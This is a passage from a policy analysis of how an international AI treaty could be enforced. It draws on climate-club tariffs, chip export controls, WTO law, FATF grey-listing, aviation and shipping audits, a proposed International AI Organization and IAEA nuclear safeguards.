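Nordhaus considered tariffs based on the carbon in each product, but found they would do little to persuade countries to join a climate agreement. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tariff on the emissions in exported power would hardly affect it. A tariff on the AI content of goods would have the same weakness, because a country could use forbidden AI mainly at home or in its armed forces.

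He tested the uniform tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region joins the club only if joining serves its economic interest, and the club is stable if no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Cut in emissions if all regions joined | Effect of the tariff |
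|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at a tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at a tariff of about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The tariff fails at a target carbon price of $100 because membership costs rise steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. At medium tariffs, a club with a $100 target even produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than one with a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

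Nordhaus gives an example in which the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries are already in the club. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, but $36.7 billion of this would come from tariffs on countries still outside the club, and that income disappears as they join. Without that income, the United States would gain $7.4 billion by joining, although staying out also costs more as the club grows.

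An AI treaty that required only light oversight would resemble the $25 club, because most governments would give up little by joining and a small tariff could be enough to persuade them. A treaty banning superintelligence would resemble the $100 club for any state that hopes to build it. In Nordhaus's model, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside a club with a 2% tariff. American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres in 2025, so a loss of that size would hardly deter them or their government.

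### Linking trade to a common good in the laboratory

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he uses a computer algorithm to find the stable club of regions, whereas real governments have to find it themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with students at two German universities to test whether people could find a stable club when retaliation was allowed.

The students played in groups of five, with 20 groups for each version of the game. In each round, every player handed in a red or a black card. A red card gave 2 points to everyone in the group, while a black card gave 5 points to the player who handed it in. As in the ten-state example, black was always better for the individual, though everyone did better if all five chose red. Players also earned either 1 or 3 points for each partner they traded with.

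After every five rounds, the groups could vote to link trade to the cards. Once they had linked the two, trade between a player with a red card and one with a black card earned nothing. If trade was worth 3 points, a player then did better with red if at least three of the other four chose red. If it was worth only 1 point, red was better only if all four others chose it.

In half the main versions of the game, a single player's vote could impose the link on the whole group. In the other half, the link needed three votes when trade was valuable and four when it was not, and if it took effect, the players who voted for it had to play red.

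| Value of trade with each partner | Votes needed to link | Groups that tried linking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | One | 19 of 20 | 15 cooperated well; four did not |
| 3 points | Three, with commitment | 19 of 20 | Almost all cooperated well |
| 1 point | One | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half cooperated well |
| 1 point | Four, with commitment | 15 of 20 | All 15 cooperated well |

When one player could impose the link, groups tried it sooner but often failed. After a failure, they failed again or gave up linking in 15 of 18 cases. Groups that needed an agreement to link took longer to start, but those that hesitated still had a good chance of succeeding later. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success required both a majority and a commitment binding that majority. A majority vote that left its supporters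 free to play black worked no better than letting one player decide.

The experiment shows how a trade threat can fail even when everybody would gain if it worked, although five anonymous students with equal payoffs are a poor model of the United States, China and Malaysia. If a few governments imposed AI trade restrictions early, hoping that others would follow, they could end up with a trade dispute and no treaty.

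### What governments have done since

Nobody has tried Nordhaus's tariff. The G7 countries helped set up the Climate Club, which opened fully in 2023 and has more than 40 members, but it has no common carbon price and no penalties for outsiders.

The European Union has come closest with its charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods, which took full effect in January 2026. Importers pay less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. This gives other governments a reason to collect the money themselves, and Turkey, which exports a lot to the Union, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. Russia instead filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

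Events in 2025 also tested the assumption that nobody retaliates. When the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, China responded with high tariffs of its own and restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Most smaller economies negotiated instead. The US tariffs were not meant to supply a common good, but the responses suggest that retaliation comes mainly from states that can do serious damage. Trade restrictions under an AI treaty could therefore provoke little retaliation from most outsiders but a great deal from the few whose participation matters most.

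### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

An AI treaty could ban members from selling AI chips, chipmaking machines and their spare parts to non-parties. Scher and colleagues include such controls in their draft treaty. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, using economic sanctions where influence and benefits are not enough.

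Unlike a tariff, withholding chips limits what an outsider can build as well as making it less attractive to stay out. It also costs members more, because Nordhaus's tariffs raise money for the countries that charge them, while a chip ban loses their chipmakers customers. Nvidia had about $17 billion in sales in China, or 13% of its revenue, in the year to January 2025, and has lobbied hard against export controls.

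The threat is credible for now because there are few suppliers. Nobody has yet mass-produced the most advanced chips without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the Netherlands has never allowed the company to sell them to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of other chipmaking equipment to China. If the United States and China both joined a treaty, then for many years no country outside it could build a modern chip industry without help from them or their partners.

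Chips an outsider already had would keep working, however, and smugglers would bring in more. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers typically buy through companies in third countries and falsify the paperwork. Traders similarly evaded the ozone treaty by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, and in 1997 its parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports.

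How much this smuggling matters depends on where the treaty sets its limits. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100s can reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. The middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is 140 times that number, so no realistic export control could keep a determined state below the ceiling. Controls could still keep it well behind the leading developers, who train models on hundreds of thousands of newer chips in one place. Export controls can therefore slow an outside state's progress toward superintelligence, but only inspection or intelligence could show that the state was staying below a low ceiling.

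Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to make its own. A senior American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. According to Reuters, Chinese engineers had also built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine by early 2025. The machine had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

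Chinese chips remain fewer and less efficient than American ones, so threatening to withhold chips still puts some pressure on China. But that pressure weakens each year, and Beijing has already discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the American chips they were allowed to have. If Beijing is turning down chips to protect its own industry, it will not join a treaty to get them.

South Korea's experience with CFCs suggests that control over a country's supplies is less durable leverage than control over its access to foreign customers. South Korea could soon have made all the CFCs it wanted, but it could not replace its customers abroad. The same might hold for a country with its own AI chips and a large export industry.

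Trade restrictions would be much harder to impose if the United States were the country staying out. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle stop supplying the chipmaking machines, memory chips and processors that American companies depend on. But it is hard to imagine them doing so, because all four rely on the United States for their defence and their own companies would lose their best customers.

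### Refusing AI services at the border

Parties could also refuse to buy AI from outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from countries that fall short of international standards, and that they also control chip exports to those countries.

The easiest target is a company that openly sells access to its model over the internet. A government can order the company to stop, make app stores remove its app, and forbid local businesses to pay it. Individuals could still connect through a private network that hides their location, but banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which have auditors and something to lose, would mostly obey. Italy's data protection authority briefly shut off ChatGPT in 2023 and ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, both times over privacy.

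Models that anyone can download are harder to exclude. A European company could take a model from a country outside the treaty, train it a little further and sell it under a new name. The original developer may not have been paid for the model anyway, so a ban would cost that developer little.

Goods designed or produced with AI's help would be hard to restrict, because a drug, a car part or a piece of software carries no mark of the model used to help create it. The ozone treaty's parties faced the same problem with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs and gave up on restricting them, even though they had a physical substance to test for.

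Governments could put the burden of proof on importers instead. A 2021 American law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, which, like AI, leaves no trace in the finished product. Customs officers stop these goods unless the importer can show otherwise. But that law covers only one region and a list of companies, whereas AI may soon contribute to almost everything an economy sells. At that point, asking importers to document the AI in each product would amount to a ban on nearly all trade. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be less drastic, and simpler because nobody would have to trace AI's role in each product.

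### When safety measures look like rivalry

Governments already use trade restrictions against each other for reasons other than safety. The United States restricted chip sales to China mainly to slow Chinese military modernisation. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had generally refused such sales, began to consider them case by case. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls were about money and advantage.

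China has used its own controls in the same way. In October 2025 it announced sweeping limits on rare earth exports, including those for advanced chips. Within weeks it suspended the limits for a year under a trade truce in which the United States also suspended some of its controls.

If a treaty body later asked for restrictions on an outsider, the outsider would have reason to suspect that its rivals wanted to hold it back. It might also doubt that they would lift the restrictions once it joined. The ozone treaty's exemption for complying outsiders helps with both worries because it states exactly what a country must do to regain its trade. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and let the treaty body decide who qualifies, based on published evidence. Existing controls would also have to end for countries that joined. If a new member still could not buy chips because of an older dispute,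 other governments would see little point in joining.

Trade restrictions would look most like safety measures if the United States and China imposed them together, since neither would normally help the other gain a commercial advantage. But smaller countries might then suspect the two of protecting a shared lead, and exempting countries that follow the treaty's rules without joining would only partly solve that problem.

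### What world trade law allows

Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty would probably break the ordinary rules of the WTO, to which nearly all the relevant countries belong. The WTO's main agreement on goods forbids most outright bans on imports and exports, and requires each member to treat all other members alike. A separate agreement covers services such as online access to AI models, and a country's duties under it depend largely on what that country has promised for each sector. A WTO member keeps its rights under these agreements even if it stays out of an AI treaty, so the treaty's parties would need an exception to restrict trade with it.

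The WTO's general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, if they do not discriminate unjustifiably or serve as disguised protection for local industry. A government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, which could be difficult when experts disagree about the danger. It would also have to restrict its own companies. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could in principle ban foreign online gambling to protect public morals, but faulted the ban because American law seemed to allow some domestic companies to take remote bets on horse races.

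The security exceptions are broader. A member may take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including those involving trade in nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and war or another emergency in international relations. It may also act to carry out its duties under the UN Charter, which would include complying with a binding Security Council decision.

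The United States maintains that each government alone can judge whether this exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, because the conflict between the two countries was plainly an emergency. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium also responded to an emergency. A slowly growing danger from AI might not count as one either, unless a country outside the treaty was openly racing to build superintelligence. Controls on chips with military uses would have a better chance of being accepted.

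Getting a waiver from the WTO would be safer than relying on an exception. The Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel armies from selling diamonds, forbids its members to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, and in 2003 the WTO's members granted a waiver for these restrictions. Nordhaus wanted to go further and amend trade law to authorise his tariff and forbid retaliation. But a waiver or an amendment would need wide support, and the countries outside an AI treaty that it was meant to pressure would have strong reason to oppose either one.

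Losing a case would not necessarily force a government to lift its restrictions. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing. China complained about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place. Legality matters more for how outsiders respond, since a state hit by an unlawful ban can more easily justify retaliation and find allies for it.

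The most useful precedent for an AI treaty is a dispute over shrimp imports. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998, partly because the United States had demanded essentially the same rules everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles about as well, made a serious effort to negotiate, and won in 2001 with the ban still in force. By the same reasoning, members of an AI treaty could probably refuse trade with a country whose safeguards were inadequate, but they would have to judge those safeguards by what the country's regulators achieved, not by whether it had joined the treaty or copied members' laws.

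## Can states be graded on how well they police their own companies?

If members of an AI treaty refuse to trade with countries whose safeguards are inadequate, somebody has to judge those safeguards. Companies build most advanced AI, so this mostly means judging whether a country's regulators have the right laws and can make developers obey them. State certification is an international judgement that a country's regulation and supervision meet an agreed standard.

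International organisations in finance, aviation and shipping have graded states using versions of this approach for decades. They have little power to punish anyone, but banks, aviation authorities and port inspectors use their assessments to decide whom to deal with.

### Grading countries on dirty money

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of the proceeds of crime. After the attacks of September 2001, it took on the financing of terrorism too. It has about 40 members. No treaty established it, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies.

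Many of the recommendations tell governments what to require of banks, such as checking who their customers are and reporting suspicious payments. About once a decade, a government undergoes a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries and organisations examine how well it is doing this. They rate the country's laws against each recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. They also visit the country and rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict launderers and confiscate their money. A country with too many failing grades usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF publishes its name.

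Countries that agree to a plan with deadlines go on the grey list. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 of them as of June, including Kuwait, Vietnam and Haiti. Iraq joined that month and Algeria left after completing its plan, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). The black list is much shorter. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF still asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but asks only for closer scrutiny of dealings with Myanmar.

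The grey list carries no formal penalty, but the political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks impose an informal one. Regulators fined banks close to $2 billion in 2021 for weak controls on money laundering, so banks have good reason to avoid risky customers. They may struggle to tell which foreign customers are risky, and the list gives them a simple test. Payments involving listed countries become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The listed country's own banks then press their government to adopt stricter rules.

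In a talk about her later book on the subject, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, the year before the present lists began, and that more than 100 did six years later. Almost all listed countries passed such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, moved more slowly than some listed countries.

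Countries often had to fix these laws to leave the list, so it is unsurprising that most did. But they started behind the unlisted countries and overtook them, which a worldwide trend cannot easily explain. It is much less clear whether the laws achieved their purpose, partly because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Morse found fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopted strong laws, but she warned that governments worried about terrorism may do many other things at the same time.

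### How much does a bad grade cost?

Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the financial damage in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been gray-listed. Many other things affect foreign investment, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, and all their variants and combinations came to 2,842 variables.

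They chose among these with lasso, a form of regression that drops variables which add little to its accuracy. They ran it once to find the best predictors of capital inflows and again to find the best predictors of listing, and kept every variable that either run selected. They then estimated the effect of listing itself using an ordinary regression with those variables.

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with a margin of error from 4.6% to 10.5%. Since the data are quarterly, a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion in each affected quarter. The result depends partly on the length of the period treated as the listing. Kida and Paetzold included three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the fall is 4.8% of GDP. Listings also make up only 0.7% of their observations, so a few unusual episodes could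 greatly affect the estimate.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same country. Because banks may react while an evaluation is still under way, Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss when they left the list, probably because banks that have closed accounts with one another are slow to reopen them.

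Other researchers doubt that listing does any financial harm. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) repeated earlier work with more complete records of listings and no longer found a fall in bank lending. They later found no link between listing and foreign investment or World Bank aid either. They point out that banks may hardly need the FATF's list, because they have many competing lists and can buy detailed information on individual clients. Governments may reform mainly because they believe a listing will hurt them.

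The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence that it costs money. The mere belief that listing costs money would be a weak foundation for an AI treaty, because a government with a lot at stake would check how large the losses really were. It would be safer for members to attach a definite consequence to a bad grade, as aviation authorities do.

### Grounding a country's airlines

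The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, sets minimum standards for air safety. Its auditors check whether each government can enforce them, for example whether it licenses pilots properly and follows up on the dangers its inspectors find. ICAO publishes the results and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a government seems unable to oversee its airlines, but it cannot ground planes.

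National authorities can keep foreign planes out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether foreign governments, rather than individual airlines, meet ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines may not add routes to the United States, and American airlines may not sell seats on the country's airlines as their own. ICAO declared a safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. Thailand overhauled its regulator and satisfied ICAO in 2017, but the FAA did not restore its top rating until 2025.

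The European Union has kept its own list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban every airline that a country licenses. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the national carrier Garuda and a few others in 2009, and lifted the last bans in 2018. An AI treaty could similarly readmit a well-run company before its home regulator had fully recovered.

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft, navigation and training explain much of that fall, so it doesn't show how much the audits contributed. The bans matter only to countries whose airlines want to fly abroad, and similar bans would not affect a government that builds AI for its own use in the same way.

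### Ports that inspect every ship

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose a country that supervises ships lightly. The International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, audits flag countries but cannot punish them.

Port authorities grade states on how well they police the ships registered under their flags, and they can back up those grades by delaying ships or turning them away. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982, and other regions have followed. Inspectors check a ship's certificates and condition, and they can detain it until the owner repairs it. The authorities also rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships from badly ranked flags more often. A careless government therefore raises costs for every owner who uses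 its flag, and it can lose registration fees when those owners register their ships elsewhere.

These inspections also cover ships from countries that never joined. The main conventions on safety at sea and pollution from ships require parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Staying out therefore brings little commercial advantage, because a country's ships must still meet the rules to enter a member's port.

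Under a similar rule for AI, a developer from a non-party would have to pass the same tests as a member's developer before it could sell in a member's market. But port inspectors can find most of what they need to know on board the ship, whereas a regulator who tests a finished model may learn little about how or where it was trained. Ports also can't inspect ships that avoid them. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers, some flying false flags, have carried Russian oil while staying away from Western ports.

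### An International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues adapt these systems to AI in their 2023 proposal. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies or models. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could reliably enforce them, probably by grading outcomes as the FATF does.

They suggest that each country should issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe their data, hardware and training plans in advance. Companies that train large models would also need a general licence, which would depend on good security and a record of following the rules. The third kind would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Their operators would have to turn away unlicensed customers, account for all the chips they bought and report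 anyone who trained a frontier model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training above the same 10^24 FLOP threshold, but this proposal would allow it under supervision.

Members would apply the import bans and chip controls described earlier to any country without a certificate.

| Field | Who grades countries | Who acts on a bad grade | What the country can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
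| Finance | FATF | Foreign banks, mostly by choice | Cheap payments and perhaps investment |
| Aviation | ICAO, the FAA and the European Union | American and European authorities | Air routes |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization and port inspectors | Port authorities | Time and trade, through detentions |
| AI (proposed) | IAIO | Governments of certified countries | Sales of AI products and supplies of chips |

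National regulators would do the inspecting, so international staff would not see most company secrets. That should appeal to the United States and China, but it would also make the IAIO depend heavily on what regulators told it. Some standards would require knowledge of the latest methods. For these, Trager and colleagues suggest, a government could recommend a rule without revealing the technical reason for it, though other countries would find such a rule harder to accept.

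The larger plans published since then do not centre on state certification. Scher and colleagues (2025) would have American and Chinese inspectors approve individual training runs instead of grading national regulators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the IAIO proposal, co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025). Like the IAIO proposal, it draws lessons from other industries, but it calls for a framework built around the United Nations. Trager and colleagues had left open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the powers with a veto there have conflicting interests in AI.

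### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Members can free ride on trade restrictions too. A member that refuses an outsider's products bears the cost itself, while all members benefit from the pressure on the outsider.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. To stay certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets.

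Suppose a country earns 40 units a year from AI trade with the United States, 30 from China and 30 from all the other members, and could earn 20 from an uncertified country. Trading with the uncertified country would gain it 20 but put the other 100 at risk, so it does better by enforcing the restriction, even if it doesn't care about AI safety. Punishing a violator usually requires states to coordinate, but under this rule a violator would escape punishment only if states agreed to let it.

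The scheme depends on large markets, so losing one could undo it. If the United States left, the country would get 60 from the remaining members by staying, or 60 from the United States and the original outsider by leaving. If any other member also left, the country would gain more by leaving than by staying. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade of exits.

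The condition also needs enforcing. If Germany kept buying AI from an uncertified United States, the IAIO would have to decertify Germany, and everyone else would have to give up German AI products too. Members might prefer to overlook the breach, and the threat of decertification would then lose its force.

Existing systems include milder versions of the condition. The FATF grades countries partly on whether they can take measures against black-listed states, and shipping conventions require parties to apply the conventions' rules to the ships of non-parties. But isolating North Korea's banks costs most countries very little, and no system of this kind has required its members to give up a major trading partner.

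### From audit to recertification

Monaco's recent experience suggests a realistic timetable. European evaluators published a critical report on it in January 2023, and the FATF put it on the grey list 17 months later, in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years after the listing, its reforms passed a preliminary review, but an on-site check was still to come (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco left the list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months.

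Imagine a certified country called Velland that moves at the same pace. It has a good licensing law, a regulator with eight employees, and 30,000 AI chips in its data centres. Its companies sell $800 million of AI services a year to other certified countries.

IAIO auditors approve the law, but when they ask operators to account for their chips, the records cover only 26,000. They also find that a data centre rented 2,000 chips to an unlicensed company without the regulator noticing. If these were H100s, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about six days on the assumptions used earlier.

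Velland gets a year to find the missing chips and hire people who can audit a training run. It finds most of the chips, but parliament holds up the regulator's budget. In month 17 the IAIO withdraws the certificate, and the other members' trade laws take effect. Velland's companies lose their $800 million of foreign sales and can no longer buy chips from certified countries. Velland's largest developer, which had opposed a stronger regulator, now lobbies for one, much as banks did in grey-listed countries.

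Parliament pays for thirty inspectors, and Velland asks the IAIO to monitor its companies directly until the inspectors are ready. In month 45, after a visit confirms that the new inspectors can catch violations, the IAIO restores the certificate. If sales recovered only as far as capital inflows did in Lagarda and Verastegui's study, $320 million to $560 million would return.

This pace might be acceptable for routine oversight, but it would be far too slow to enforce a ban. The 4,000 missing chips could have finished a forbidden training run in about three days. The IAIO would need a way to suspend a country within days when the evidence was serious.

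### Objections to grading

Governments can pass laws that nobody applies. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Yet FATF evaluators found that in nearly all countries, banks and other firms were at best moderately effective at preventing money laundering. The usual remedy is to grade results as well as laws, and the FATF round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives results more weight.

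Auditors can also test a system by trying to break its rules. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms to set up anonymous companies for them. Firms in tax havens followed the rules on checking customers' identities more often than firms in rich countries. IAIO auditors could try to rent computing power for an unlicensed training run. That would expose careless operators, but probably not a secret project that a government was protecting.

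Politics can influence who gets a bad grade. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Fixed thresholds and published evidence make such bargaining harder, and Trager and colleagues would put independent experts and countries without leading AI companies on the IAIO's board. Many governments would still be suspicious of the grades, because American or Chinese companies could gain customers whenever a competitor's home country failed.

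Poor countries may suffer most. Morse notes that money-laundering rules are one of the reasons why Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, and why Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had none. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse, 2020) also found that new international banking rules had unintentionally reduced trade finance in weaker economies.

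The IAIO's offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf would help small countries, which would not need to build their own technical agencies. ICAO members have given similar help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials. A country without large data centres would also have little to supervise, so a short declaration and occasional checks might be enough.

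The IAIO would not cover AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues defend this exemption by arguing that companies do most of the leading work and that military arms control would take much longer to negotiate. The aviation and shipping conventions also exempt military aircraft and warships. But an unsafe warship endangers few people abroad, whereas a military superintelligence could endanger everyone. A government could also move a project from a company to its defence ministry to avoid supervision. The exemption is tolerable in a treaty on commercial AI, but it would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

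Grading is also weakest against the most powerful states. The FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although its evaluators gave the country failing marks in 2016 for letting people hide who owned companies. It has grey-listed other members, including Turkey, which it had earlier threatened to suspend, and South Africa. But banks can stop doing business with South Africa far more easily than with the United States. In AI, few countries could realistically stop buying from both American and Chinese companies, so an organisation that depended on trade restrictions would hesitate to fail either country.

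The United States and China could instead assess each other, as the FAA assesses countries that ICAO has already audited. Each would have good reason to look for failings that an international body might overlook. But other countries would have no reason to trust a rival's accusation unless an independent party could check the evidence.

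## What would make states accept inspection?

Independent inspectors can check an accusation only if governments let them in. Inspectors who see enough of a data centre to confirm that it complies with an AI treaty may also learn how a leading model works, or what the armed forces use it for. A government that complies may therefore still want to keep inspectors out, and its rivals cannot tell whether it is protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

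The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off prevents many agreements that both sides would otherwise want. States have some reason to fear spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked under the cover of United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed buildings used by Saddam Hussein's security services.

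The race model by Aarne and Petrie can show how inspection could either stabilize an agreement or undermine it. With the values in their example, a state does better by cheating if moving first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 80% for each side without inspection and 60% with it, because inspectors would discover a breach sooner. Inspection then makes the agreement stable. But if one side's inspectors also brought home secrets that raised its chance back to 80%, that side would do better by cheating.

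### From declared sites to undeclared ones

Governments had the same worry about commercial secrets when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass their reactor technology to foreign competitors, especially since the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept any inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The offer did not limit American weapons, but it would place a similar burden on American companies. The standard inspection agreement also limited routine visits to the points where inspectors could follow nuclear material through a plant.

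Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration, mostly at declared sites. Iraq had such an agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly.

The discovery led the United States, the IAEA and others to promote stronger safeguards, according to *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons, 2022). In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, a further agreement between a state and the agency. It is meant to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

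A state with a protocol must also report on its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. The state may hide secret designs, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

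### How the Additional Protocol spread

No state has to accept the protocol, and it spread slowly. Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, counted 109 states with a protocol in force in June 2011, fourteen years after the model text. The IAEA counted 144 in June 2025, 138 of which also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's board on 9 June 2026 that 140 states had both, after Somalia and Guinea had joined.

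Much of this growth came from persuasion. Japan organises a group of governments that promote the protocol, and it told the board that the IAEA cannot credibly rule out secret nuclear work in a country without a protocol. The EU calls the two agreements together the current standard. The United States pressed individual governments. It succeeded with Japan and Indonesia but failed with Egypt, according to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gibbons's book. Egypt has long refused further nuclear obligations while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

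Suppliers also applied pressure. Australia sells uranium only to states with a protocol, according to *Australia's uranium export policy*, from its foreign ministry (DFAT). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, considered a similar condition for the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. By 2009 South Africa was the main objector, according to Pretorius (2013), although it had accepted a protocol in 2002. In 2011 the group settled on a rule that accepts either a protocol or, for the time being, a regional inspection system, which suited Argentina and Brazil.

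Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil still opposes making the Additional Protocol the standard for safeguards, because the protocol is voluntary. Brazil also has technology to protect. In 2004 it refused to let inspectors fully see its enrichment centrifuges, and the IAEA agreed to checks that followed the uranium without exposing the whole machines. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most of them have little nuclear industry, but they include Argentina, Brazil and Egypt.

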